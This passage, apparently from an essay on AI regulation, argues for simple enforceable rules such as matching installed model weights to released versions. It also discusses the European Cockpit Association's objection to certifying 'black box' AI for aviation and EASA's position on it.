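Simple categories are easier to enforce. An inspector can establish whether a device is locked, but two experts may disagree for months about whether test data are representative. Vague requirements also favour companies that can afford persuasive consultants. Regulators should keep simple rules where they measure the right thing. "The installed weights must match a released version" is as easy to enforce as "the algorithm must be locked", without implying that performance is fixed. Experts can also settle difficult questions once and turn the results into simple limits, such as a list of approved cameras or a ban on new misses of advanced disease.

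The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has raised a more basic objection. It told Halldale that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. If "the same standards" means the same level of safety, EASA agrees, and says introducing AI cannot lower expectations. If it means the same evidence, neural networks could not qualify, because nobody can trace each weight to a requirement. An authority could reasonably exclude them from the most dangerous functions on those grounds, as EASA has for now. But requiring the same evidence for less critical functions would rule out systems that might prevent accidents, even where tests, limits and monitoring show they are safe enough.
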